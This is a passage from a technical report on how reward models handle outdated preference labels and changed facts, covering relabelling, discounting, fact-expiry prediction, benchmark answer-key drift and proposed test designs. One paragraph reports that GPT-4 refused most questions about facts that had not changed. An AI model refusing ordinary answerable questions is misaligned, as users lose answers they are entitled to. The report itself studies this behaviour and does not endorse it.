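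The average score can also mislead. If 1% of an archive concerns matters that have changed, a γ close to 1 will score best in a test on recent labels, because more data helps with the other 99%. That would be the best single setting for the company's archive, but the reward model would still get the changed matters wrong.

### Forgetting only what changed

A company can relabel the old pairs whose judgments depend on something that has changed, instead of lowering the weight of every old pair. Suppose its archive holds 100,000 pairs, including the 1,000 in the ten-period example. Relabelling takes 800 new judgments and leaves the other 99,000 pairs at full weight. A γ of 0.5 takes no new judgments, but it makes those 99,000 pairs worth only about 30,000. The company can also add pairs that contain the new answer, which reweighting cannot do.

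Nobody appears to have published a test of selective relabelling on dated preferences. In a loosely related case, Meta's chatbots often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, partly because the reward model favored English answers. Meta collected extra preference pairs to correct this bias and added other training examples based on the failures. On a difficult test set, the share of replies in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. The bias wasn't caused by the age of the data, and Meta made several changes at once, but the result suggests that targeted data can help correct a specific fault.

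The hard part is finding the right pairs. A search for "Saturn" and "moons" will find most of the comparisons about moon counts. Pairs influenced by disclaimers are much harder to find, because a disclaimer may have affected a choice that was supposedly about dosage, and no keyword identifies those pairs.

*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) tries to locate the changes automatically. Its system predicts how a user will rate answers from 21 language models, picks one answer, and receives a rating for that answer alone. Suppose a user who liked short, formal answers starts to want long ones. Dropping older ratings or giving them less weight weakens what the system has learned about both length and formality, so it has to relearn the user's preference for formal answers, which hasn't changed.

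PEARL keeps a matrix, A⁻¹, that records how uncertain the system is about different features. Write g for the list of numbers that represents a user and an answer. The uncertainty about that answer is √(gᵀA⁻¹g), and it normally shrinks with every rating. If a prediction misses by more than that user's running average, however, the system adds some uncertainty back:

A⁻¹ ← A⁻¹ + η · (r − r̂)² · g gᵀ,

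where r is the rating, r̂ is the prediction and η controls the size of the correction. Only uncertainty about answers that share features with this one increases. The system then becomes more willing to try such answers and learn from the new ratings.

Under simulated changes in the preferences of 1,500 users, PEARL beat windows and discounts by 3 to 10 percentage points. When preferences stayed the same, it did about as well as a system that always picks the answer with the highest predicted rating, and under moderate change it did 4 points better. This supports the case for selective forgetting, but in a much smaller problem. PEARL has about 100,000 parameters and chooses among finished answers, whereas a reward model has billions and shapes what a policy writes.

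It may also react too quickly. The running average gives 70% of its weight to the latest error, so a change registers after one rating, which Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy present as an advantage. In their experiments, the correction was triggered in about 40% of interactions. But a single unexpected rating can easily be noise, as the inconsistent kidney choices showed, and the formula treats a careless rating the same way as a real change in preference.

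Other recent work avoids using the archive. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) updates a model based on how a user responds to its answers. After 50 interactions with another language model playing the user, the updated model had a win rate above 85% against its starting version. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) finds that putting example pairs of answers in a reward model's prompt is not enough to adapt it, so it adds the time people took to decide, which most old archives probably don't record. Both methods suit a developer that can keep collecting feedback from its users, but neither identifies which old labels are still good.

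### Expiry dates for facts

Facts of the same kind often stay true for similar lengths of time, so a company could give each comparison its own expiry date. In *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*, Zhang and Choi (2023) trained small language models to predict how long a statement stays true. For "The last Summer Olympic Games were held in Athens", the correct prediction is four years. The training data came from dated facts in Wikidata and from phrases about duration in news stories.

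On facts drawn from real search queries, the predictions came within three years of the true duration 65% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the average duration. Their mean error was still about eight years, versus almost eleven for the guess, so some predictions must have been badly wrong.

Zhang and Choi then used the predictions on 322 questions, about half of which had a different answer in 2021 than in 2018. They had two systems with knowledge from 2018. T5 answers from memory, and DPR looks things up in an old copy of Wikipedia. For each answer, they multiplied the system's confidence by the predicted probability that the fact would last through the three-year gap. The table shows calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1:

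| Adjustment to confidence | T5 | DPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.265 | 0.433 |
| Same reduction for every answer | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Reduction based on predicted duration | 0.131 | 0.235 |
| Zero for answers known to have changed | 0.116 | 0.172 |

Predicting durations roughly halved the error. But the uniform reduction, which resembles a discount on everything old, achieved 63% of that improvement for T5 and 88% for DPR. Much of the benefit came from trusting old answers less in general. (The uniform version still needed the predicted durations to set the size of the reduction.)

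The predictions may be more useful for deciding what to check. In another test, the system kept T5's answer unless the fact had probably changed, in which case it looked the fact up in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia. It made 46% as many lookups as a system that checked every question and was slightly more accurate (20.5% compared with 19.6%). Both accuracies are low, but the reduction in lookups suggests that a company could use such predictions to choose which pairs to relabel.

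A general chatbot might be bad at picking out questions with outdated answers. When Zhang and Choi put the same questions to GPT-4, it declined to answer 95% of those whose answers had changed, but also 79% of those whose answers had not. A company that sent every refused question to annotators would save little work.

These experiments concern confidence in answers, so applying them to preference pairs is an inference. The natural rule would be to weight each pair by the probability that the fact behind it still holds. A pair about the capital of Australia would keep nearly all its weight for decades, while one about a team's head coach would lose most of it in a few years.

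Saturn's moon count shows how the rule could fail. The count of 146 dates from 2023 and lasted about two years. Suppose a company labeled a pair in autumn 2024 and correctly predicted that the count would last two years. If it measured those two years from the label date, it would trust the label until autumn 2026, about 18 months too long. Zhang and Choi acknowledge that their method has this flaw because it ignores when a fact began. The next count, 274, lasted only about a year, so past durations would have been a poor guide to it. It seems safer to use an expiry date as a reminder to check a pair than as a reason to delete it.

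### Is the latest preference the right target?

Discounting older comparisons assumes that people's most recent preferences are the best guide to what they want. That is reasonable for a question about the present whose answer has changed, if the annotators have kept up with the news. It is wrong for a question about the past. If a prompt asks how many moons Saturn was known to have in 2020, a label that ranks 82 above 146 never goes out of date, but discounting reduces its weight along with the others. For such cases, Son and colleagues suggest a variant that discounts pairs by their distance from any chosen date, in both directions.

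When annotators judge conventions, the latest labels may be mostly noise. Suppose that 55% of annotators prefer one of two answers in every period. With 1,000 equally weighted comparisons, the probability that the less popular answer comes out ahead by chance is below 0.1%. With a γ of 0.5, it rises to about 4%. The most recent batch also gets half of the total weight, so one unusual day of labelling can matter more than a year of earlier labels.

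Real changes can reverse too, as New Zealanders' growing tolerance of one blasphemous phrase did between 2021 and 2025. In 2025, 53% called it totally unacceptable. A prediction from the 2021 survey alone would have been too low, and one from an equal mix of the three earlier surveys would have been slightly too high. A γ of 0.5 per survey gives 51%, and a γ of 0.72 gives 53%. Nobody could have known in 2021 to choose 0.72, and if the share had kept falling, the 2021 figure alone would have predicted better. A moderate discount hedged between those two outcomes, a reversal and a continued fall.

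The policy also stays in use after training ends. Son and colleagues acknowledge that people will be using a model that reflects their past preferences, however recent the labels were during training. If a company retrains once a year, a fashion that lasts six months isn't worth following.

These considerations suggest a different method for each kind of datedness:

| What has changed | Method that suits it | Main danger |
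|---|---|---|
| Taste on most topics, gradually | Discount factor, chosen on recent labels | Less precision on everything that stayed the same |
| Guidelines or annotators, on a known date | Window that starts on that date | Loss of older labels that still apply |
| A fact with a public record | Relabelling, with new pairs that contain the new answer | Missed pairs |
| Many facts that nobody is tracking | Expiry dates that prompt a check | Changes that come unusually early |
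| One convention, such as disclaimers | New pairs that differ only in that convention | Mistaking a brief fashion for a lasting change |

No method in the table removes a preference for older facts that comes from the base model. Discounting older comparisons might even strengthen it. Christian and colleagues found that differences inherited from base models narrowed as reward models trained on more preference pairs, and a steep discount is much like training on fewer pairs.

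Moral judgments don't fit any row of the table. Keswani and colleagues found that people's choices don't provide enough information to explain why a judgment changed, and a weight based on age uses even less. If a chatbot has shifted its users' views, discounting older comparisons would make the next model adopt that shift sooner. A developer could still give newer moral judgments more weight, but it should first ask people why they changed their minds.

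## How can a reward model be tested for dated judgments?

The usual benchmarks may not show a developer whether relabeling old pairs has improved the reward model. If a benchmark's answer key still lists 146 moons for Saturn, it counts a reward model as correct for scoring 146 above the newer figure of 274, and correcting the model lowers its benchmark score.

### Why existing tests can miss the fault

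*When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined how outdated the answer keys of five popular sets of factual questions have become. The researchers selected the questions whose answers can change and used a search system to find each answer as of July 2025. They then compared these answers with the benchmarks' own and with those of eight language models released in 2023 and 2024. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still lists China as the world's most populous country, so a model that correctly answers India is marked wrong.

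They used three measures, all calculated only on the time-sensitive questions:

- The dataset drift score is the share of questions whose benchmark answer no longer matches the current one.
- The evaluation misleading rate is the share on which a model gives the current answer and the benchmark marks it wrong.
- The temporal alignment gap is the share of a model's answers that match current facts, minus the share that match the benchmark. A positive gap means that the model is more up to date than the answer key.

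| Benchmark | Year | Time-sensitive questions | Drift score | Misleading rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 2017 | 2% | 37% | 9–20% |
| BoolQ | 2019 | 14% | 64% | 8–17% |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | 10% | 24% | 10–24% |
| TruthfulQA | 2022 | 20% | 37% | 8–23% |
| SelfAware | 2023 | 11% | 28% | 11–22% |

About 70% of the alignment gaps were positive. However, the 64% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions counted as having outdated answers is probably too high. According to the published scores, GPT-4o mini matched both the benchmark's answer and the current one on about 61% of these questions. That is possible only where the two answers agree, so at most about 39% of the answers should have changed. The search system also made mistakes on about one in ten of the questions that people checked, so some answers that look outdated may still be correct.

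Under 1% of TriviaQA questions and about 7% of TruthfulQA questions have outdated answers. Even with a corrected answer key, a reward model could get all of these questions wrong and still score well overall.

Benchmarks made for reward models can have the same weakness. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a reward model usually scores four answers to a prompt and gets a point if it scores the correct one highest. Of the 1,865 prompts, 475 test factual accuracy. Nine language models wrote the answers to these, sometimes under instructions to include subtle errors. GPT-4o then sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of each four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of prompts on which the two models disagreed.

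That check removes mistakes that only one of the labellers makes. But suppose a fact changed in 2024, after GPT-4o's knowledge ends, and GPT-4o marks the older answer as accurate. If Claude doesn't know about the change either, the older answer becomes the correct one. If Claude does know, the two disagree and the prompt disappears. In neither case does the benchmark reward a model for accepting the newer fact. (This follows from the procedure. Malik and colleagues spot-checked the labels but did not sort them by date.)

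Many of the wrong answers are also unlike outdated ones. One answer about cricket includes a "bat-smacking bonus", which has never existed. A reward model might easily reject that answer and still prefer one that was correct two years ago.

The labeller may also affect scores through the training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using either the Tulu or the Skywork preference set. The models trained on Tulu scored 8.5 to 12.9 points higher on factual accuracy. GPT-4o had also labelled the Tulu pairs, so part of that lead could come from matching GPT-4o's judgments, including those based on outdated knowledge.

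### Building a test

A better test would compare a reward model's choices on facts that changed with its choices on facts that didn't.

1. **Choose facts that changed after the label date.** Hossain and colleagues found thousands of changes of office-holder in Wikidata, and the same method would find recent ones. People should check each change against a dated source, because an AI labeller would bring its own cutoff. They should also note whether the change came before or after the base model's cutoff. A reward model whose base never saw the new fact may simply not know it.

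2. **Write answers matched in length and style.** "Saturn has 274 known moons" and "Saturn has 146 known moons" differ only in the number. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) gives a reason for such care. It finds that several surface features are unevenly spread between preferred and rejected answers in the Skywork data, and that reward models often rely on such features too heavily. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models lean slightly toward text from their own base model, so the same person or template should produce both answers.

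3. **Add stable facts of similar difficulty.** These show how well the reward model does when nothing has changed recently. The wrong answers have to be tempting, since an outdated answer was once right and still appears in plenty of text. Changes from long ago work well. Nigeria moved its capital from Lagos to Abuja in 1991, so "Lagos" was once correct, but every current model has had ample text about the move.

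4. **Repeat each question for an earlier date.** The date belongs in the question, so that the same two answers can serve for both versions. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) uses a set of 675 two-choice questions like this, in which one option is right now and the other was right in a stated year. The document-currency test in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* likewise included old citations at dates when they were still correct.

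5. **Balance how familiar the names are.** A new minister's name is often rarer than the predecessor's, and some reward models seem to score rare words lower whatever their date. The test should therefore include changes that brought in the more familiar name, such as a former president's return to office, and report the two groups separately.

Test questions should stay private. Pęzik and colleagues withhold theirs to prevent leaks, and run their benchmark for developers who ask. Even private tests need new questions regularly, because a change from 2025 will already be in the training data of a base model trained in 2027.

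### An invented example

Suppose that a developer runs this test with 200 changed facts and 200 stable ones. (All the results here are invented.) The reward model prefers the right answer on 116 of the changed facts, or 58%, and on 170 of the stable ones, or 85%. The gap is 27 percentage points. If the questions are independent, its 95% interval is

0.27 ± 1.96 · √(0.58 · 0.42 / 200 + 0.85 · 0.15 / 200) = 0.27 ± 0.08,

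or roughly 19 to 35 points. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the gap. The model made 54 more mistakes on the changed facts than on the stable ones.

But the gap doesn't show that the model favors older answers, since the model preferred the newer answer on 116 of 200 questions. Perhaps it is instead bad at telling office-holders apart.

The earlier-date questions can distinguish these explanations. A model that always picks the older name gets all 200 of them right and all 200 current ones wrong. A model that ignores dates picks the same name both times, so it gets exactly one version of each question right. With 116 correct on the current questions, it would have 84 correct on the earlier ones. The developer might see any of these results:

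| Right on earlier-date questions | Older answer preferred, both versions together | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| 84 of 200 | 168 of 400 (42%) | The model may be ignoring dates, and it leans toward newer names |
| 116 of 200 | 200 of 400 (50%) | The model struggles at both dates but leans neither way |
| 170 of 200 | 254 of 400 (64%) | The model leans toward older answers |

Only the last result supports the claim that the reward model gives lower scores to newer facts. To confirm that a model ignores dates, the developer can check whether the name it scores highest ever changes between the two versions of a question.

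The size of each score difference matters too, because a slightly higher score for the newer answer may not outweigh a policy's existing tendency to give the older one.

In RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues include questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and check whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A developer could make a similar comparison for Saturn's moon count by writing the answer 274 in several ways. If the scores of those versions differ by more than the scores of 274 and 146 do, wording is affecting the reward more than the fact is.

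### Separating the base model from the labels

A gap on changed facts doesn't reveal its cause. An experiment with four reward models could separate the base model's contribution from that of the labels. Suppose that one base model's knowledge ends in December 2022 and the other's in December 2024. Researchers train each on preference pairs judged in January 2023 and, separately, on pairs judged in January 2025. They then test all four on facts that changed in 2023 and 2024. This table gives some possible gaps between stable and changed facts, in percentage points (again invented):

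| Old base, old labels | Old base, new labels | New base, old labels | New base, new labels | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 27 | 5 | 5 | The base model |
| 27 | 5 | 27 | 5 | The labels |
| 27 | 16 | 16 | 5 | Both, each adding a share |
| 27 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Old labels and an old base in combination, so updating either is enough |
| 27 | 27 | 27 | 5 | Either one alone, so the developer has to update both |
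| 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 | Neither date; perhaps wording, or changed facts that are harder than the stable ones |

Paying annotators to relabel the archive would waste money if the first pattern appears, and a newer base model would not help if the second does. The design tests two of the three possible routes, the base model and conflicting labels. The third is wording that earlier raters rewarded. To test it, researchers could write a second version of every test answer in the older style, for instance with an opening disclaimer. If newer answers score well only with the disclaimer, the problem is style.

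Two hundred facts of each kind would be too few to reliably tell a gap of 27 points from one of 16. If each gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, the difference between two independent gaps has a margin of about 12. With 800 facts of each kind, that margin falls to 6. Testing all four models on the same questions should reduce it further. The researchers would also need to train each model several times, because a single training run can be unusual.

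Preference sets labeled at different dates are hard to match. They should have the same annotators, guidelines and number of pairs. If both sets use the same answers from 2022, annotators labeling the later set have few newer facts to reward. If each set uses answers from its own time, the answers' wording changes along with the label date. Running the test both ways would show how much the choice of answers matters.

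#### What comes closest

Christian and colleagues studied values with a similar design, using two base models and two preference sets. The choice of set made little difference to the gap between the base models. Malik and colleagues found nearly the opposite for factual accuracy. With the same preference data, their five smaller base models differed by at most about 6 points, and changing the data had a larger effect. On mathematics, the base model generally mattered more than the data. Results on values are therefore a poor guide to results on dated facts. Neither study varied the dates.

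TiMaGPT, ChronoGPT-Instruct and DatedGPT, the three model families that Qian and colleagues included in their experiments, may be better candidates than Llama and Gemma. Developers trained these three families on text from before fixed dates, and two members of one family should have more in common than models from different companies. Researchers would still have to check each model's real cutoff with a quiz.

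If the four reward models are later used to train policies, the choice of policy could affect the comparison. When Malik and colleagues trained a Tulu model by reinforcement learning, good reward models built on Tulu and trained on matching prompts raised its average on nine tasks from 54 to about 60. Three reward models built on Llama's chat model had higher benchmark scores but raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. A policy related to only one of the two base models could therefore do worse when trained with reward models built on the other, for reasons unrelated to dates.

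### Tests without an answer key

Testing a reward model on conventions, like whether a medical answer should open with a disclaimer, requires people's ratings, since these questions can't be settled from records. Each rating needs a date and a named population, such as "adults in New Zealand, September 2025", because standards differ between groups and over time.

Researchers can then compare the reward model's score differences with the ratings. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 70% of annotators preferred the version with a disclaimer in 2022 and 55% did in 2026. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 70% preference corresponds to a score 0.85 higher for the version with the disclaimer, and a 55% preference to a score 0.20 higher. If the reward model scores that version 0.8 higher on average across such pairs, its judgments are close to those of 2022.

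For moral judgments, the same comparison can show which year's annotators a reward model agrees with, but not which year's were right.

#### Re-rating old pairs

Existing preference data rarely allows this comparison. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), researchers can typically see the prompt, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one. The paper's list doesn't include the date of the label or the population it came from.

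A developer with dated labels could produce the missing ratings by showing a fixed sample of its old pairs to new raters. It should recruit them in the same way as the original annotators and give them the same guidelines. The original labels then represent judgments from the earlier date, and the new labels represent current judgments. *JudgeProfile* (2026) is a small precedent in which seven people judged 23 pairs, mostly from existing preference sets and benchmarks. Nearly all were pairs on which AI judges had disagreed, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary pairs. The study also did not measure change over time.

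The main difficulty is that preference labels are noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. When their first preference had been slight, they preferred the same answer 59% of the time. Their tastes probably changed little in three days, so if a third of labels differ after three years, that would not by itself show that conventions had changed.

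Other tasks give steadier ratings. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators who saw the same pairs again after a delay, in reversed order, changed their ratings by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The developer therefore has to measure the noise on its own task by asking some of the new raters to repeat part of the work a few days later. Suppose agreement is 68% after a few days and 60% after three years. That eight-point difference could easily be chance with 75 comparisons at each interval, but probably not with 1,000.

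Some pairs may be useless for this test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content in PRISM, a public set of chatbot ratings, received scores across the whole scale. It suggests that people may have no real preference about routine answers and greetings, and that repeat ratings could identify such items. The developer could leave these items out of the test.

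A change of raters can look like a large change in standards. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two returning annotators marked 30.0% and 24.7% of items as stigmatising in one round, while a new annotator marked 66.7%. If the new annotator had worked alone three years later, the public would have seemed to become far more sensitive to stigma. Using many raters reduces the influence of any one person, and bringing back some of the original annotators would help to distinguish changes in their judgments from differences between raters.

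Most old pairs have only a few labels, so the developer should look for shifts in preference across groups of pairs that share a feature, such as a disclaimer in just one answer. The developer should use half of the new ratings to find the groups whose majority has reversed and the other half to test the reward model. Otherwise, the developer will tend to select groups that reversed by chance. The reversed groups can serve as the changed items and the steady groups as the stable ones.

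For moral judgments, the new raters should also write down their reasons, because their choices alone don't reveal them. Few of the original annotators will have recorded theirs, so comparing reasons over time may require a third round of ratings on the same pairs.
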